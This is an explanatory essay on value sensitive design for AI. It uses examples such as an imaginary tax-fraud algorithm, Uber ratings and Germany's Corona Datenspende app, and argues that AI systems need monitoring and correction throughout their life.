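# Monitoring AI systems throughout their life so that they can be restricted or redesigned

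## What is value sensitive design?

Value sensitive design (VSD) is a method for building human values, such as privacy or fairness, into a technology during its design. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington have worked on it since the mid-1990s. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) mentions projects on browser privacy, implantable medical devices and information systems for transitional justice, which is how a society deals with past atrocities. Since 2020, some VSD theorists have argued that, for artificial intelligence, this work must continue after launch, because a system that learns may stop serving the values its designers intended.

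In their 2006 chapter *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning set out the method and use "value" broadly to mean whatever a person or group considers important in life. They hold that a technology's properties make some values easier to realise and others harder, but that the outcome also depends on what people do with it. They give the example of an online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail, which makes it easy for colleagues to hold one another to account but hard for them to keep anything private.

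On this view, an AI system consists of the software, the people who run it and act on its outputs, and the rules those people follow, and a designer has to judge all of these. For example, two firms could use the same program to score job applications and still subject applicants to quite different systems. In one firm, a recruiter reads every application and glances at the score, while in the other, company policy is to reject the lower-scoring half unread.

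The developer of a system is the organisation that builds it, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. A tax office that writes its own software is both, whereas a hospital that buys a product is only a deployer. VSD distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but do not use it. Designers often forget indirect stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, whose designers considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but paid too little attention to patients' privacy. One person can be both kinds of stakeholder, like a city planner who uses a simulation to compare road schemes and also lives in the city. Monitoring means repeatedly measuring a system's inputs, outputs and effects on people while it is in use.

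### The three investigations

VSD uses conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In a conceptual investigation, which is largely desk work, the design team asks whom the technology will affect and how, which values are at stake, and which value should take priority when two conflict. The team produces a map of stakeholders and working definitions of the values that are precise enough to test a design against.

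An empirical investigation studies the people concerned through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. It provides evidence about how they understand and rank those values, including any gap between what they say and what they do. The same methods serve later to find out whether a finished design worked. A technical investigation studies the technology itself. The team examines how an existing mechanism helps or hinders a value, or builds a new one to support it. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026), a systematic review of VSD as applied to AI, still describes the method in these terms.

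An early project on cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser, shows how teams move back and forth between the three. Friedman, Edward Felten and their colleagues began with the concept of informed consent. Drawing on the ethics of research with human subjects, they broke it into five criteria: disclosure of likely benefits and harms, comprehension, voluntariness, competence, and a clear opportunity to agree or decline. They then checked versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from 1995 to 1999 against these criteria. The browsers had improved, but in 1999 both still accepted every cookie unless the user changed the settings, and neither explained what good or harm a particular cookie might do.

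So the team redesigned Mozilla, an open-source browser, adding a sidebar that listed each cookie as it arrived and a tool for managing it immediately. Evaluating the design as they built it led them to add another criterion, minimal distraction, to their original definition of consent. People who are interrupted too often may start to accept or decline cookies without thinking, which makes asking them pointless.

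Indirect stakeholders can change a project just as much. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues studied whether a large screen with a live view of a plaza could give office workers some of the benefits of a real window. Because the camera filmed everyone who crossed the plaza, the researchers also surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed 30 in depth. More women than men worried about the invasion of privacy, regardless of whether one person or millions would see the pictures.

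In the 2006 chapter, Friedman and colleagues warn that unforeseen values and conflicts often emerge once people use a system, and they advise designers to keep the technical architecture flexible enough to respond. The builders of UrbanSim, a program that simulates how cities grow, kept its component models separate so that they could add or change one when new concerns came up. The advice does not cover who should keep looking for such values and conflicts, or for how long.

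### From a value to a design requirement

The instruction "respect privacy" is too general for a programmer to carry out. In *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2013) proposed a tool for making values specific, called the value hierarchy, which has three levels. The top level is the value itself. The middle level consists of norms, which state what respecting or pursuing that value means in a given context. The bottom level consists of design requirements, which are specific enough for someone to build and check.

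Designers have to settle what they mean by the value before working downwards, because different meanings lead to different products. In *Design for values*, van de Poel (2024) gives the example of privacy in an e-health app. Privacy may mean that people control what others know about them, or it may mean secrecy, where others do not know. The following shows both meanings at each of the three levels.

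| Level | Privacy as control | Privacy as secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Privacy |
| Norm | Users decide, once they know the purpose, which data to share with whom | The app collects as little personal data as its main functions allow |
| Design requirements | A database that keeps track of each decision; an interface where users can make and later revise it | Anonymous storage where possible; deletion after some time |

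Privacy can also mean that data stay within the setting where sharing them is appropriate. Most people think it appropriate to tell their doctor about an illness but would not want their employer to know. A team that adopts this interpretation has to establish such norms first and then build the app so that it can control where data go.

Designers can also use the hierarchy from the bottom up. They ask what an existing requirement is for, and so reconstruct values that nobody wrote down. Designers translate one layer into the next rather than deducing it, according to IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming. Every step in either direction therefore takes some judgement, and a product can meet all its requirements and still fail the value at the top. For example, if users of the e-health app click through the sharing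 screen without reading it, the database will record decisions that they didn't really make.

### A fixed list, or the people affected?

Theorists of VSD disagree about where designers should get their values. Friedman and colleagues list thirteen values that often matter in designing information systems. Nine of them rest on moral theories of duty or of consequences: privacy, autonomy, trust, accountability, informed consent, freedom from bias, human welfare, property, and usability for everyone. The other four are courtesy, calmness, people's sense of identity, and environmental sustainability. Critics reply that designers should draw each project's values from its stakeholders. The disagreement is fairly mild, since Friedman and colleagues call their list a heuristic, doubt that any list could be complete, and also recommend interviews.

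*Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) points out that both routes have gaps. Designers who work from a list may overlook a value that matters in their case but is not on it. Even a listed value can take a form that only the people concerned could describe. Friedman and colleagues imagine older people judging a video system that lets relatives look in on them. One is happy for her family to know that she has visitors, so that they do not worry, but does not want them to know who the visitors are. The designers could not have learned of this distinction from seeing "privacy" on a list.

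Asking people what they value has its own weaknesses. Some people cannot put an important value into words, so Friedman and colleagues suggest interviewing them about a hypothetical situation or an everyday event rather than directly about a value such as trust. Designers may also have missed some of the people who matter most. And some things people care about do not belong in a design. Van de Poel observes that some people consider it important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age, but this does not make discrimination morally valuable. He wants stakeholders' values to be critically examined, possibly through collective deliberation, rather than leaving designers or their clients to decide alone.

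Umbrello and van de Poel think the original thirteen values are not enough for AI, because it raises some ethical problems that older information technology raised less or not at all. They would combine the two routes by starting from a list made for AI, such as that of the European Union's high-level expert group (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), and adding what stakeholders bring up.

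There is some evidence that the older list is closer to current thinking than this suggests. In *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) ran four workshops in which 17 early-career AI researchers, nearly all of them students, matched VSD's values to the cards of a responsible-AI toolkit from Nokia. The study found that VSD's values aligned closely with those common in work on responsible AI. This was a modest test, because the participants were people who build AI and the organisers gave them both the values and the cards, so the exercise was unlikely to reveal a value missing from both.

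Combining a list with interviews still seems safer, but it can miss values. If nobody names a value at the start, it gets no norm or requirement, and nobody thinks to measure it later.

### The imaginary tax office

Umbrello and van de Poel invent a case to show what machine learning adds to these difficulties. A country's tax department wants an algorithm to help civil servants find tax declarations that deserve extra scrutiny for possible fraud. The civil servants are the algorithm's direct stakeholders, and the taxpayers are its indirect stakeholders.

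The department chooses an artificial neural network, a program made of connected units. For each declaration, input units receive the tax owed, the exemptions claimed, any earlier suspicion of fraud, and perhaps the citizen's age, sex and home address. The input units influence hidden units in the middle, which in turn influence an output unit that gives a yes or a no. Numbers called weights determine how strongly each unit influences the next. The program learns by adjusting these weights, which nobody sets by hand.

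The program can learn in two ways. The department can train it on the past decisions of experienced civil servants, so that it makes similar ones. Or the department can tell it which of the scrutinised declarations turned out to be fraudulent, so that it learns to select declarations where scrutiny is most likely to detect fraud. Umbrello and van de Poel call the second way "unsupervised", although in machine learning the word normally means learning without known answers.

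Freedom from bias is an obvious value for such a system. VSD uses Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 definition, by which a computer system is biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. People can disagree about what is unfair. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) describes one such dispute, over COMPAS, a program that helps American judges and parole officers estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, answered that the program's predictions were about equally accurate whatever the defendant's ethnicity. The two sides meant different things by fairness, and a tax office would have to make a similar choice between meanings.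 It could check whether flagged citizens from each ethnic group prove fraudulent equally often, or whether honest citizens from each group get flagged equally often.

Suppose the department settles that question and starts to write requirements. The first is that ethnicity must not be an input. That is not enough by itself, because in many places a postcode is a good indicator of someone's ethnicity. A variable that stands in for another is called a proxy, and the department may also have to remove postcodes and other proxies.

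The algorithm can still be biased. The declarations in the training data may not represent the population. If the program learns from civil servants' past decisions, it may reproduce any prejudice in them. Learning from detected fraud is also flawed, because the office finds fraud only among the declarations it chose to examine. If it has long examined one group more closely, that group's fraud will be overrepresented in the data.

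Even if the department could rule out all of these sources, the network could still discriminate, according to Umbrello and van de Poel. After training, it may behave as though it followed a rule that no one wrote and that no one can easily derive from its variables. Even after the designers removed every proxy they could think of, the network might combine several harmless-looking facts, such as a certain exemption, age and amount of tax owed, into a new proxy that singles out members of one ethnic group almost as well as the postcode did.

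Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent because it is an unintended and unforeseen consequence of how the algorithm has learned. They call it opaque if people may be unable to detect it by inspecting the algorithm. Friedman and Nissenbaum had used "emergent bias" for bias that, as Simon and colleagues summarise it, arises in use, typically some time after the design is finished, because society's knowledge or values have changed or because the actual users differ from those the designers expected. This can happen even if the software hasn't changed. In the tax office, the bias comes from what the network has learned and can be present from the first day.

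Umbrello and van de Poel think the department could reduce the problem by having the algorithm optimise for a fair selection of cases as well as for the amount of fraud it finds. This would make a biased result much less likely, but still possible, and the system's opacity limits how anyone could detect it. If officials cannot find a biased rule by inspecting the network's weights, they have to look for it in the declarations the system selects, and a network that keeps learning may change how it selects them by next year.

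## Why check values again once a system is in use?

The tax department could test its algorithm before launch, find no bias and still treat some citizens unfairly a few years later. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) explains why careful design cannot rule this out. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Technology has unintended consequences for three reasons: lack of care, ignorance and indeterminacy.
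2. Designing a system for human values means taking more care, so it deals only with lack of care.
3. Ignorance and indeterminacy matter more for AI than for most older technology, because AI systems adapt themselves while people use them.
4. Therefore a carefully designed AI system can still have bad effects, and people must monitor it and be able to intervene.

### Three causes of unintended consequences

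Developers are careless when they fail to look for a problem they could have foreseen, as a tax department would be if it never asked whether postcodes reveal ethnicity. Competition encourages this carelessness. According to TU Delft's web article *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*, generative AI is spreading so fast that companies trying to stay ahead have hardly any time to think about values, which van de Poel calls worrying.

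Developers are ignorant, in van de Poel's sense, when they could not reasonably have known about a problem. For example, the network might have formed a proxy for ethnicity that shows up only in a kind of declaration too rare to appear in the department's tests. Indeterminacy means that the facts are not yet settled. Suppose parliament creates a new tax exemption three years after launch, and most of the people who claim it belong to one ethnic group. How the algorithm treats them depends on a law that nobody had thought of when the department ran its tests.

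Designers can reduce indeterminacy by limiting what people can do with a product, so the claim that designing for values only adds care is a little too strong. Van de Poel himself mentions the chain saw, which runs only while the user presses both the rear handle and a lock-out switch, so a hand is unlikely to touch the chain. Likewise, the tax department could stop its network from learning after launch. But people build learning systems to cope with situations they cannot predict, and the department would lose that benefit. Stopping the learning would also not prepare the network for changes in next year's tax law.

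The three causes are often hard to tell apart. After something goes wrong, people may disagree about whether more care would have prevented it, and the developer has an interest in saying that nobody could have known. Monitoring is needed to catch harmful systems whatever the cause, since careless developers release them too, and probably release more of them than careful developers do.

Some researchers would rather build moral reasoning into the system so that it keeps its own development within bounds, an approach they call machine ethics. Van de Poel rejects it, partly because in 2023 he thought artificial moral intelligence was still very far off. That reason is weaker now that language models discuss moral questions fluently, although fluency does not prove good judgement. He also argues that, however capable AI is, adding another complex part to a complex system creates new ways for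 it to go wrong, and people would still have to check whether the moral part worked.

### Uncertainty that more research cannot remove

De Reuver, van Wynsberghe and colleagues (2020) make a related argument in *Digital platforms and responsible innovation* about platforms such as eBay, Uber and smartphone operating systems. They say VSD assumes that designers face only epistemic uncertainty about which values a technology will affect, meaning that they do not know enough yet and more interviews or tests would help. Platforms also involve ontological uncertainty, which more knowledge cannot remove at the design stage because a platform's uses are not yet settled. The owner does not control how people deal with one another on the platform, and other firms can add apps without involving the owner.

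Their example is eBay, where people have advertised children, spouses, and boyfriends or girlfriends for sale. They conclude that a platform's provider has to keep looking for new ethical issues for as long as the platform exists. The example is weaker than the argument, because eBay's designers could have guessed that somebody would try to sell something that nobody should sell, even if they could not have guessed what.

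Uber, which de Reuver and colleagues also discuss, is a more convincing case. Drivers and passengers rate each other anonymously without having to give reasons, and Uber uses drivers' ratings to assign work. Some drivers worried that prejudiced passengers would mark them down, so they avoided certain areas or groups of people, and their fear of bias led to bias against passengers. This effect came from many people reacting to one another over time, so interviews before launch would probably not have revealed it.

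How far this applies to AI depends on the system. A program that scores tax declarations has one job and a known group of users, so its designers can learn a lot through research. A general-purpose chatbot is much more like a platform, because people use it for things its developer never planned and other firms build products on it.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

In earlier work, van de Poel distinguished between a system's intended value, which its designers aim for, and its realised value, which comes about in use. A system embodies a value if its designers intended that value and the system serves it when used properly. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to hold back floods and it does so. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody its wearer's well-being, although its designers intended it to. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because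 nobody designed it for that.

A single bad outcome proves little about a system. A self-driving car, for example, may crash because of misuse or a freak event. Anyone who monitors a system has to look for patterns in its outcomes and then decide what explains them.

This second step can be difficult. Uber hides passengers' names and photos until a driver has accepted the ride, which should make it harder to discriminate, but drivers can still cancel afterwards. De Reuver and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Ge and colleagues (2016), which found that Uber drivers in Boston cancelled more than twice as often on passengers with African American-sounding names as on those with white-sounding names. The company should try to change drivers' behaviour if they are misusing a good design, and change the design if it is at fault. But a company that gets to define "proper use" can blame its users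 for almost anything, so when many users behave in the same way, designers ought to treat that behaviour as normal use.

Van de Poel makes a similar argument about unintended harms. He considers a recommender system (a program that suggests what to read or watch) that regularly helps to enclose people in bubbles of like-minded opinion. In his terms, the system does not embody untruth, because nobody designed it for that. But he argues that if such harm keeps occurring, the designers acquire a duty to redesign the system.

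This gives a moral argument for monitoring, since designers cannot fulfil that duty without finding out what their system does. But if the duty begins only when designers learn of the harm, they can avoid it by not looking for harm, so they also need a separate duty to look.

A system can also "disembody" a value, van de Poel's term for adapting itself so that it no longer serves that value under normal circumstances. Learning in use can quickly defeat a developer's intentions. Microsoft's Twitter bot Tay picked up habits of speech from other people's tweets, and a group of internet trolls took advantage of this. Microsoft shut the bot down in less than a day because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. A tax algorithm that kept learning could go wrong far less visibly, because taxpayers would see only their own letters from the department.

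### What still changes when the model does not learn

Many AI systems do not learn from their users as Tay did. The developer of a language model usually fixes its weights after training, and they stay the same until the developer releases a new version. Van de Poel's claim that AI systems are self-learning is therefore false as a generalization. His definition of AI also covers older programs that follow hand-written rules, and many of those never learn.

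A weaker form of the argument still holds, because van de Poel counts people and the rules they follow as parts of an AI system. Both can change even if the model cannot. Suppose the tax department also runs a chatbot that answers taxpayers' questions, using an outside supplier's model, whose weights are fixed. The examples below are invented.

| What changes | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Users | At first, mostly accountants use the chatbot. Later, people who know little about tax do so too, and they cannot spot its mistakes. |
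| Inputs | A new law leads people to ask about rules that the model's training data do not cover. |
| Prompts | An official edits the chatbot's standing instructions to make its answers shorter, and it stops mentioning the right to appeal. |
| Stored memory | The software saves a mistaken note that a user is married and gives it to the model in later conversations. |
| Connected tools | The department lets the chatbot change payment plans, so a wrong answer can become a wrong payment. |
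| New versions | The supplier replaces the model, and the department's old test results no longer describe the one in use. |

These changes need different kinds of checking. When someone plans to edit a prompt or connect a tool, the department can test the system again before the change takes effect. It can do the same with a new version if the supplier announces it. But users and their questions change without anyone planning it, and memory builds up separately for each user, so the department will notice these changes only if it keeps measuring. Some of them are forms of drift, for which there are statistical tests.

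Much of the argument from the weaker premise also applies to ordinary software, which gets new users, inputs and rules too. How closely to monitor a system should then depend on how often its parts and surroundings change and how much harm it could do, rather than on whether it learns. A chatbot with fixed weights, a memory and access to people's payments may need closer monitoring than a small program that learns within narrow limits.

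### When people's values change

Even if a system and its uses stayed the same, people might come to judge it differently. Van de Poel, in *Design for value change* (2018), pointed out that work on value sensitive design had paid little attention to how values change while people adopt and use a technology. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, describe five ways such changes can happen.

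A new value may emerge, as sustainability did in the twentieth century. An old value may become relevant to a particular technology, as health did to wind turbine design after studies found that turbine noise can cause problems for people living nearby. Priorities may shift. Car designers had concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers, but gradually paid more attention to cyclists and pedestrians. People may also understand a value differently. They once thought of privacy more as having a room of one's own, and now commonly think of it in terms of data. Finally, a value may lead to new requirements even though its meaning and priority stay the same, as when the European Union banned battery cages to protect animal welfare.

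In the tax department's case, the public might come to care less about catching fraud and more about sparing honest taxpayers from investigation. The algorithm would then fall short even if it selected the same declarations as before. Officials could not detect this from its outputs alone, so they would also have to find out what people think. Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest using large surveys, such as the World Values Survey, and ValueMonitor, a tool that traces values in texts even when the texts do not name them. These can show trends across a society, but they are unlikely to show what wrongly suspected taxpayers think of one algorithm.

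A change in what people value is not always a reason to change a system, since people can also become less tolerant. But Van Der Weij and colleagues argue that moral values themselves can change, for instance through new experiences. When some people began to wear Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, others felt it intruded on their privacy even when it was not collecting information. This was a reason to think of privacy as more than control over data.

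Checking values again can also be circular, because a technology can influence the values by which people judge it. Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest that social media, by spreading negative emotions, can lead people to care more about security and avoiding threats. If a company checked its platform only against its users' current values, the platform might pass partly because it had changed them. To notice this, the company would need a record of the original values and the reasons for choosing them.

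### Can a system embody values at all?

Some scholars object to all talk of embedding values in AI because, they argue, computer code cannot contain values. In their view, people attribute values to a technology because of what it does in society, and the technology in turn changes how people understand those values. This idea, that technology and society shape each other, is called co-production.

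The critics' examples include an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering, which Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker (2019) studied on a social network. The advertisement was designed to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. An algorithm auctioned each opportunity to show an advertisement, and young women cost more to reach because other advertisers were competing for them. The bias came from the combination of the code and the advertisers' bids.

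The critics also discuss Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, which its designers built to protect Israeli lives. Suppose Hamas finds a tactic that gets missiles past it. The critics ask whether the system has then lost that value, even though its code is the same. Van de Poel could answer that it has not. On his definition, a system disembodies a value only by adapting itself, and here only the realised value has fallen. This answer is consistent, but it also shows the limits of thinking about embodied values, because the people the system is meant to protect need to know whether it protects them now.

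The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that developers can certify a system's values by examining its code, or restore them by rewriting the code alone. It also strengthens the case for monitoring. If a system helps or harms people through its relations with them, its effects can change when the people change, so a test at launch can't establish what those effects will be later.

Different groups may see different values in the same system, which makes monitoring harder. For example, some people see Iron Dome as a means of defence, while others see it as a tool of domination. An operator that checks only for the values the designers intended will miss what other people object to.

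### The Collingridge dilemma

Finding a problem is of little use if nobody can fix it. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, whose design would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air pollution it would cause.

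The dilemma is too pessimistic when put as a strict argument. The argument is that people can never control a technology, because they do not know what to change while it is new, and changing it is too hard once it is established. But knowledge and the difficulty of change both grow gradually, so there may be a period when people know enough to act and can still make changes. Monitoring can make this period start earlier, but it cannot delay its end, because it does not keep the technology easy to change.

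Systems become harder to change over time for several reasons. As de Reuver and colleagues explain, people join a platform because others already use it, which makes it hard for them to leave. Once other firms' products depend on the platform, its owner can hardly make fundamental changes. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article from the *UCLA Law Review*, adds that groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct attempts to control it. After five years, the tax department might have dismissed the inspectors who used to select declarations by hand, and the treasury might have come to rely on the extra revenue. The department would then have no quick alternative, even if there were clear evidence of bias.

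De Reuver and colleagues think the only solution is to consider values throughout a system's life and make its design flexible enough to change. Genus and Stirling point out that many readers reduce Collingridge's advice to monitoring and searching for errors. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies in which people can find and correct mistakes quickly and cheaply. The tax department could follow this advice by keeping some inspectors, letting them select a share of the declarations, and signing only contracts that it can end at short notice. It would pay for these measures every year, even when nothing went wrong.

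Flexibility also lets people change a system for the worse. Van de Poel accepts that more of it may lead to more misuse, and he would keep the lock-out switch on a chain saw, for example. He wants designers to decide case by case how much freedom to leave. He thinks some freedom is essential for AI, and he proposes "meta-values", such as reversibility, to govern how a system may change over time.

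## What does full-lifecycle value sensitive design ask designers to do?

Van de Poel and his colleagues have turned the case for continued checking into working methods. One is a repeating sequence of design phases, and another is a list of conditions for trying out new technology on the public. Each method requires designers to keep studying a system after launch and to be ready to change it. The methods are much vaguer about who decides that a system needs changing and how badly it must perform first.

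### Four phases that repeat

Umbrello and van de Poel divide the work into four phases:

1. Context analysis. The team studies the setting in which people will use the system. It may start from a technology, a setting or a value.
2. Value identification. The team decides which values the design should uphold, drawing on general lists as well as on the people concerned.
3. Design requirements. The team translates those values into requirements, for instance with a value hierarchy.
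4. Prototyping. The team builds and tests versions of the system, and goes on testing for as long as the system is in use. If the system fails to achieve its values, or has side effects that bring other values into play, the team redesigns it and begins another round.

In the second phase, Umbrello and van de Poel separate values a system should promote from values it should respect. A promoted value is a good the system exists to bring about, and designers try to achieve as much of it as they can. A respected value sets a limit the system must stay within. For the imaginary tax department, money for public services is a value to promote and fairness to taxpayers is a value to respect. The department should find as much fraud as possible, but it may not accept an unfair selection to raise more revenue.

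The values to be respected come from lists made for AI, such as the one by the European Union's expert group. For the values to be promoted, Umbrello and van de Poel turn to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include good health and strong institutions. These goals are so broad that a company can claim almost any product serves one. Umbrello and van de Poel warn that some large companies already use the goals on their web pages to make AI look ethical. This is one reason they insist on both kinds of value.

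Full-lifecycle value sensitive design also uses the seven AI for Social Good principles, drawn up by Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls and colleagues, as norms in the middle of the value hierarchy. The most important one for monitoring is falsifiability and incremental deployment. Under this principle, designers write requirements that a test could show the system to fail, then test them in steps from the laboratory to the outside world. For example, they could require that an algorithm flag honest citizens from every ethnic group equally often, to within one percentage point, because "the algorithm is fair" is too vague to fail a test. They could then test that requirement on old declarations, then in one tax district, then in the whole country. Designers cannot try every setting before full release, so some testing has to happen afterwards.

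### The example of Corona Datenspende

Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the phases with Corona Datenspende ("corona data donation"), an app that the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal agency for disease control, launched in April 2020. People with a smartwatch or fitness band used it to share their pulse, sleep and activity, along with their age, height, weight, gender and postcode. A faster pulse combined with less activity suggests a fever, according to *Effectiveness of Digital Forced-Choice Nudges for Voluntary Data Donation by Health Self-trackers*. The data might therefore, at best, show where the virus was spreading before the official case numbers did.

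The context was a pandemic in which governments wanted to protect public health and reopen the economy. The app promoted good health and had to respect values such as prevention of harm. The institute stored the data under pseudonyms, but somebody might still have identified the donors, and data sorted by postcode could lead to discrimination against whole neighbourhoods. Studying the context also raised the concern that using the app might not stay voluntary if employers or public transport companies began to require it. Designers can address some of these concerns with technical requirements, such as local storage and automatic deletion after a certain time.

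The institute then skipped the small trials that the fourth phase calls for and released the app. Umbrello and van de Poel understand the urgency but think this may have been unwise. They would start with very small trials and gradually make them larger, as researchers do with new drugs. Testers can check in a laboratory whether an app deletes data on time, but they have to watch people use it to learn how it changes their behaviour.

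In their example, Umbrello and van de Poel mistakenly call Corona Datenspende a contact-tracing app. Germany's contact-tracing app was the Corona-Warn-App, which, as *The Trade-Off Between Security and Freedom* describes, appeared in June 2020 and warned people who had been near an infected user. Umbrello and van de Poel discuss one side effect, that people might switch off their phones to hide whom they had met, which makes sense only for a contact-tracing app, so their context analysis partly describes a different product.

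Umbrello and van de Poel applied their method after the fact and report no monitoring data. Their example shows how a team might list values and derive requirements from them, but it doesn't show that the extended fourth phase works.

Designers had plenty to monitor. *Situational pathogen avoidance mediates the impact of social connectedness on preventive measures* reports that the app added a weekly survey about users' feelings, attitudes and behaviour in mid-October 2021. The app had at first collected vital signs and sleep data, so the addition of opinions was a good reason to review privacy and consent. In that study's sample of users, 99% had been vaccinated, compared with 70–77% of the German population. If the donors as a whole differed this much from the public, policies based on their data might have served other people badly. According to *Citizen data sovereignty is key to wearables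 and wellness data reuse*, the project ran for almost three years with more than 190,000 monthly active participants, so a team would have had time for several rounds of monitoring.

Cociancig and Heuer reviewed 37 studies that applied VSD to AI and found only one that reported repeating any phase. They excluded studies that modified the method, so their count may miss some projects of the kind Umbrello and van de Poel want. But designers using the unmodified method are also supposed to iterate.

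### Asking again which values to aim at

A team that never questions the values it started with can repeat all four phases and still measure the wrong things. De Reuver and colleagues therefore add reflexivity, as a separate activity, to VSD's conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. They call the result the TERC model, after the activities' initials, and want designers to carry out all four activities throughout a platform's life.

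Reflexivity means asking whether the system still helps realise important values and whether it has raised new ones. De Reuver and colleagues explain it with a distinction from research on learning in organisations. In first-order learning, people find better ways to reach a goal they take for granted, while in second-order learning they reconsider the goal.

Their example is ride-sharing. The cancellations in Boston pointed to bias, but Brown (2018) found that in Los Angeles, differences in service between ethnic groups were much smaller with companies such as Uber and Lyft than with traditional taxis. Women were also reporting assaults by drivers, and in 2017 a law firm sued Uber on behalf of women whom its drivers had sexually assaulted. In China, attackers raped and killed two women who had used the platform Didi, and the company suspended its car-pooling service in August 2018.

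De Reuver and colleagues argue that no value on the designers' list fully covered this violence. Freedom from bias did not cover it, because the violence would be no more acceptable if men suffered it equally often. Safety covered it only partly, because discrimination against women is part of what makes it wrong. They conclude that the companies had to recognise a new value. This is debatable, since a company that took safety seriously would have counted assaults anyway. But a team that monitored only bias could have reported progress in Los Angeles while missing the worst harm on its platform.

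De Reuver and colleagues doubt that the original designers will notice such things on their own, because the designers may be too close to the project. De Reuver and colleagues therefore want trained ethicists on the team for the whole life of the platform. This is only a partial remedy, because an ethicist on the company's payroll may also become too close to the project.

They also propose methods for different stages. Programmers test software in a "sandbox", a closed environment where it can't damage the real system. In moral sandboxing, which they also call moral prototyping, a company invites users and outside developers to do whatever they like in a sandbox, and watches for ethical as well as technical problems. The company ends the test when people find it hard to violate the chosen values or to come up with new kinds of bad behaviour. It then gives a nearly finished version to selected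 users, perhaps paying them to report problems.

After launch, the firm running the platform keeps looking for unusual behaviour and makes small changes at the platform's edges, such as to the rules for joining or what other firms' apps may access. The firm changes the core as little as possible because too many others depend on it.

Uber could use a sandbox to try out a new rating system with selected drivers and passengers, such as one that gives less weight to ratings from users who systematically mark others down out of bias, as Hanrahan and colleagues (2017) suggested. De Reuver and colleagues admit that this part of their proposal is more speculative. Prejudiced passengers may behave better when they know that researchers are watching. A trial before launch also cannot reveal uses that nobody has thought of yet, which is the ontological uncertainty that led to the model. Sandboxing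 therefore seems better suited to testing fixes for known problems than to finding unknown ones.

The TERC model makes the platform's provider responsible for all this. Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, object that this helps little in practice when the provider does nothing. Their example is software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, partly from facts such as a past sexual assault. A doctor may believe the score over the patient, who has no formal influence over the software. Pozzi and Tacq want methods that people without such influence can use themselves. They point to Turkopticon, a tool that lets workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read one another's reviews before accepting a task.

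### Keeping a system correctable

Someone must be able to correct a problem, no matter who finds it. Van de Poel's 2023 chapter addresses this with the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate about military drones. In that debate, it means that a human should make the decision to kill, with adequate information and enough time to reflect. Van de Poel applies the idea to how an AI system changes over time, which he calls its evolution.

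An organisation can control each decision made with an AI system without controlling how the system changes over time. For example, a civil servant might approve every tax investigation personally, yet nobody in the department might notice that the algorithm now selects different people than it did last year, or know how to undo the change.

Meta-values are the values a system needs so that people keep this second kind of control. Van de Poel's candidates are monitorability, transparency, accountability, adaptability and reversibility. People have to be able to see that a system has changed, find out why, and change it again or return it to an earlier state. He suggests that the system store versions of itself as it develops, so that people can go back to one as they would after a bad software update. They also need to understand the change, because otherwise the department would not know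 which version to restore, and the new one might drift the same way. He does not ask that all consequences be reversible, since going back to last year's algorithm would not help people whom the department has already wrongly investigated.

Van de Poel wants designers to build in meta-values as hard constraints, so that a learning system cannot lose them as it adapts. He does not include fairness and the avoidance of harm among them, because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context and may change. He thinks designers should address those values in each system, where they can revise them.

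Not every meta-value can be a hard constraint in software. A program can log its changes and save old copies, but it can't make an official read the log or answer for what is in it, so accountability has to come mainly from the people and rules around the program. Reversibility may also depend on them. If the department's chatbot runs on a supplier's model, the department can go back to last year's version only if the supplier still offers it, so the department needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep it available.

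"Control" may also be too strong a word. *Editors' Overview*, an introduction to a collection on experiments and new technologies, summarises Kroes's argument that the word loses its standard scientific meaning when people apply it to systems made of technology and society. A chemist can keep everything in a flask constant except the substance under study, but the tax department cannot do the same with parliament, the economy and taxpayers' habits. Van de Poel accepts much of this argument. He expects unintended consequences to keep occurring and asks only that people remain able to correct the system.

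### Conditions for experimenting on the public

If nobody can predict what a new technology will do, releasing it is a kind of experiment on the people it affects. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, asks when such an experiment is acceptable. He calls a technology experimental if people have limited experience of operating it. Google Glass was experimental by this definition, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not.

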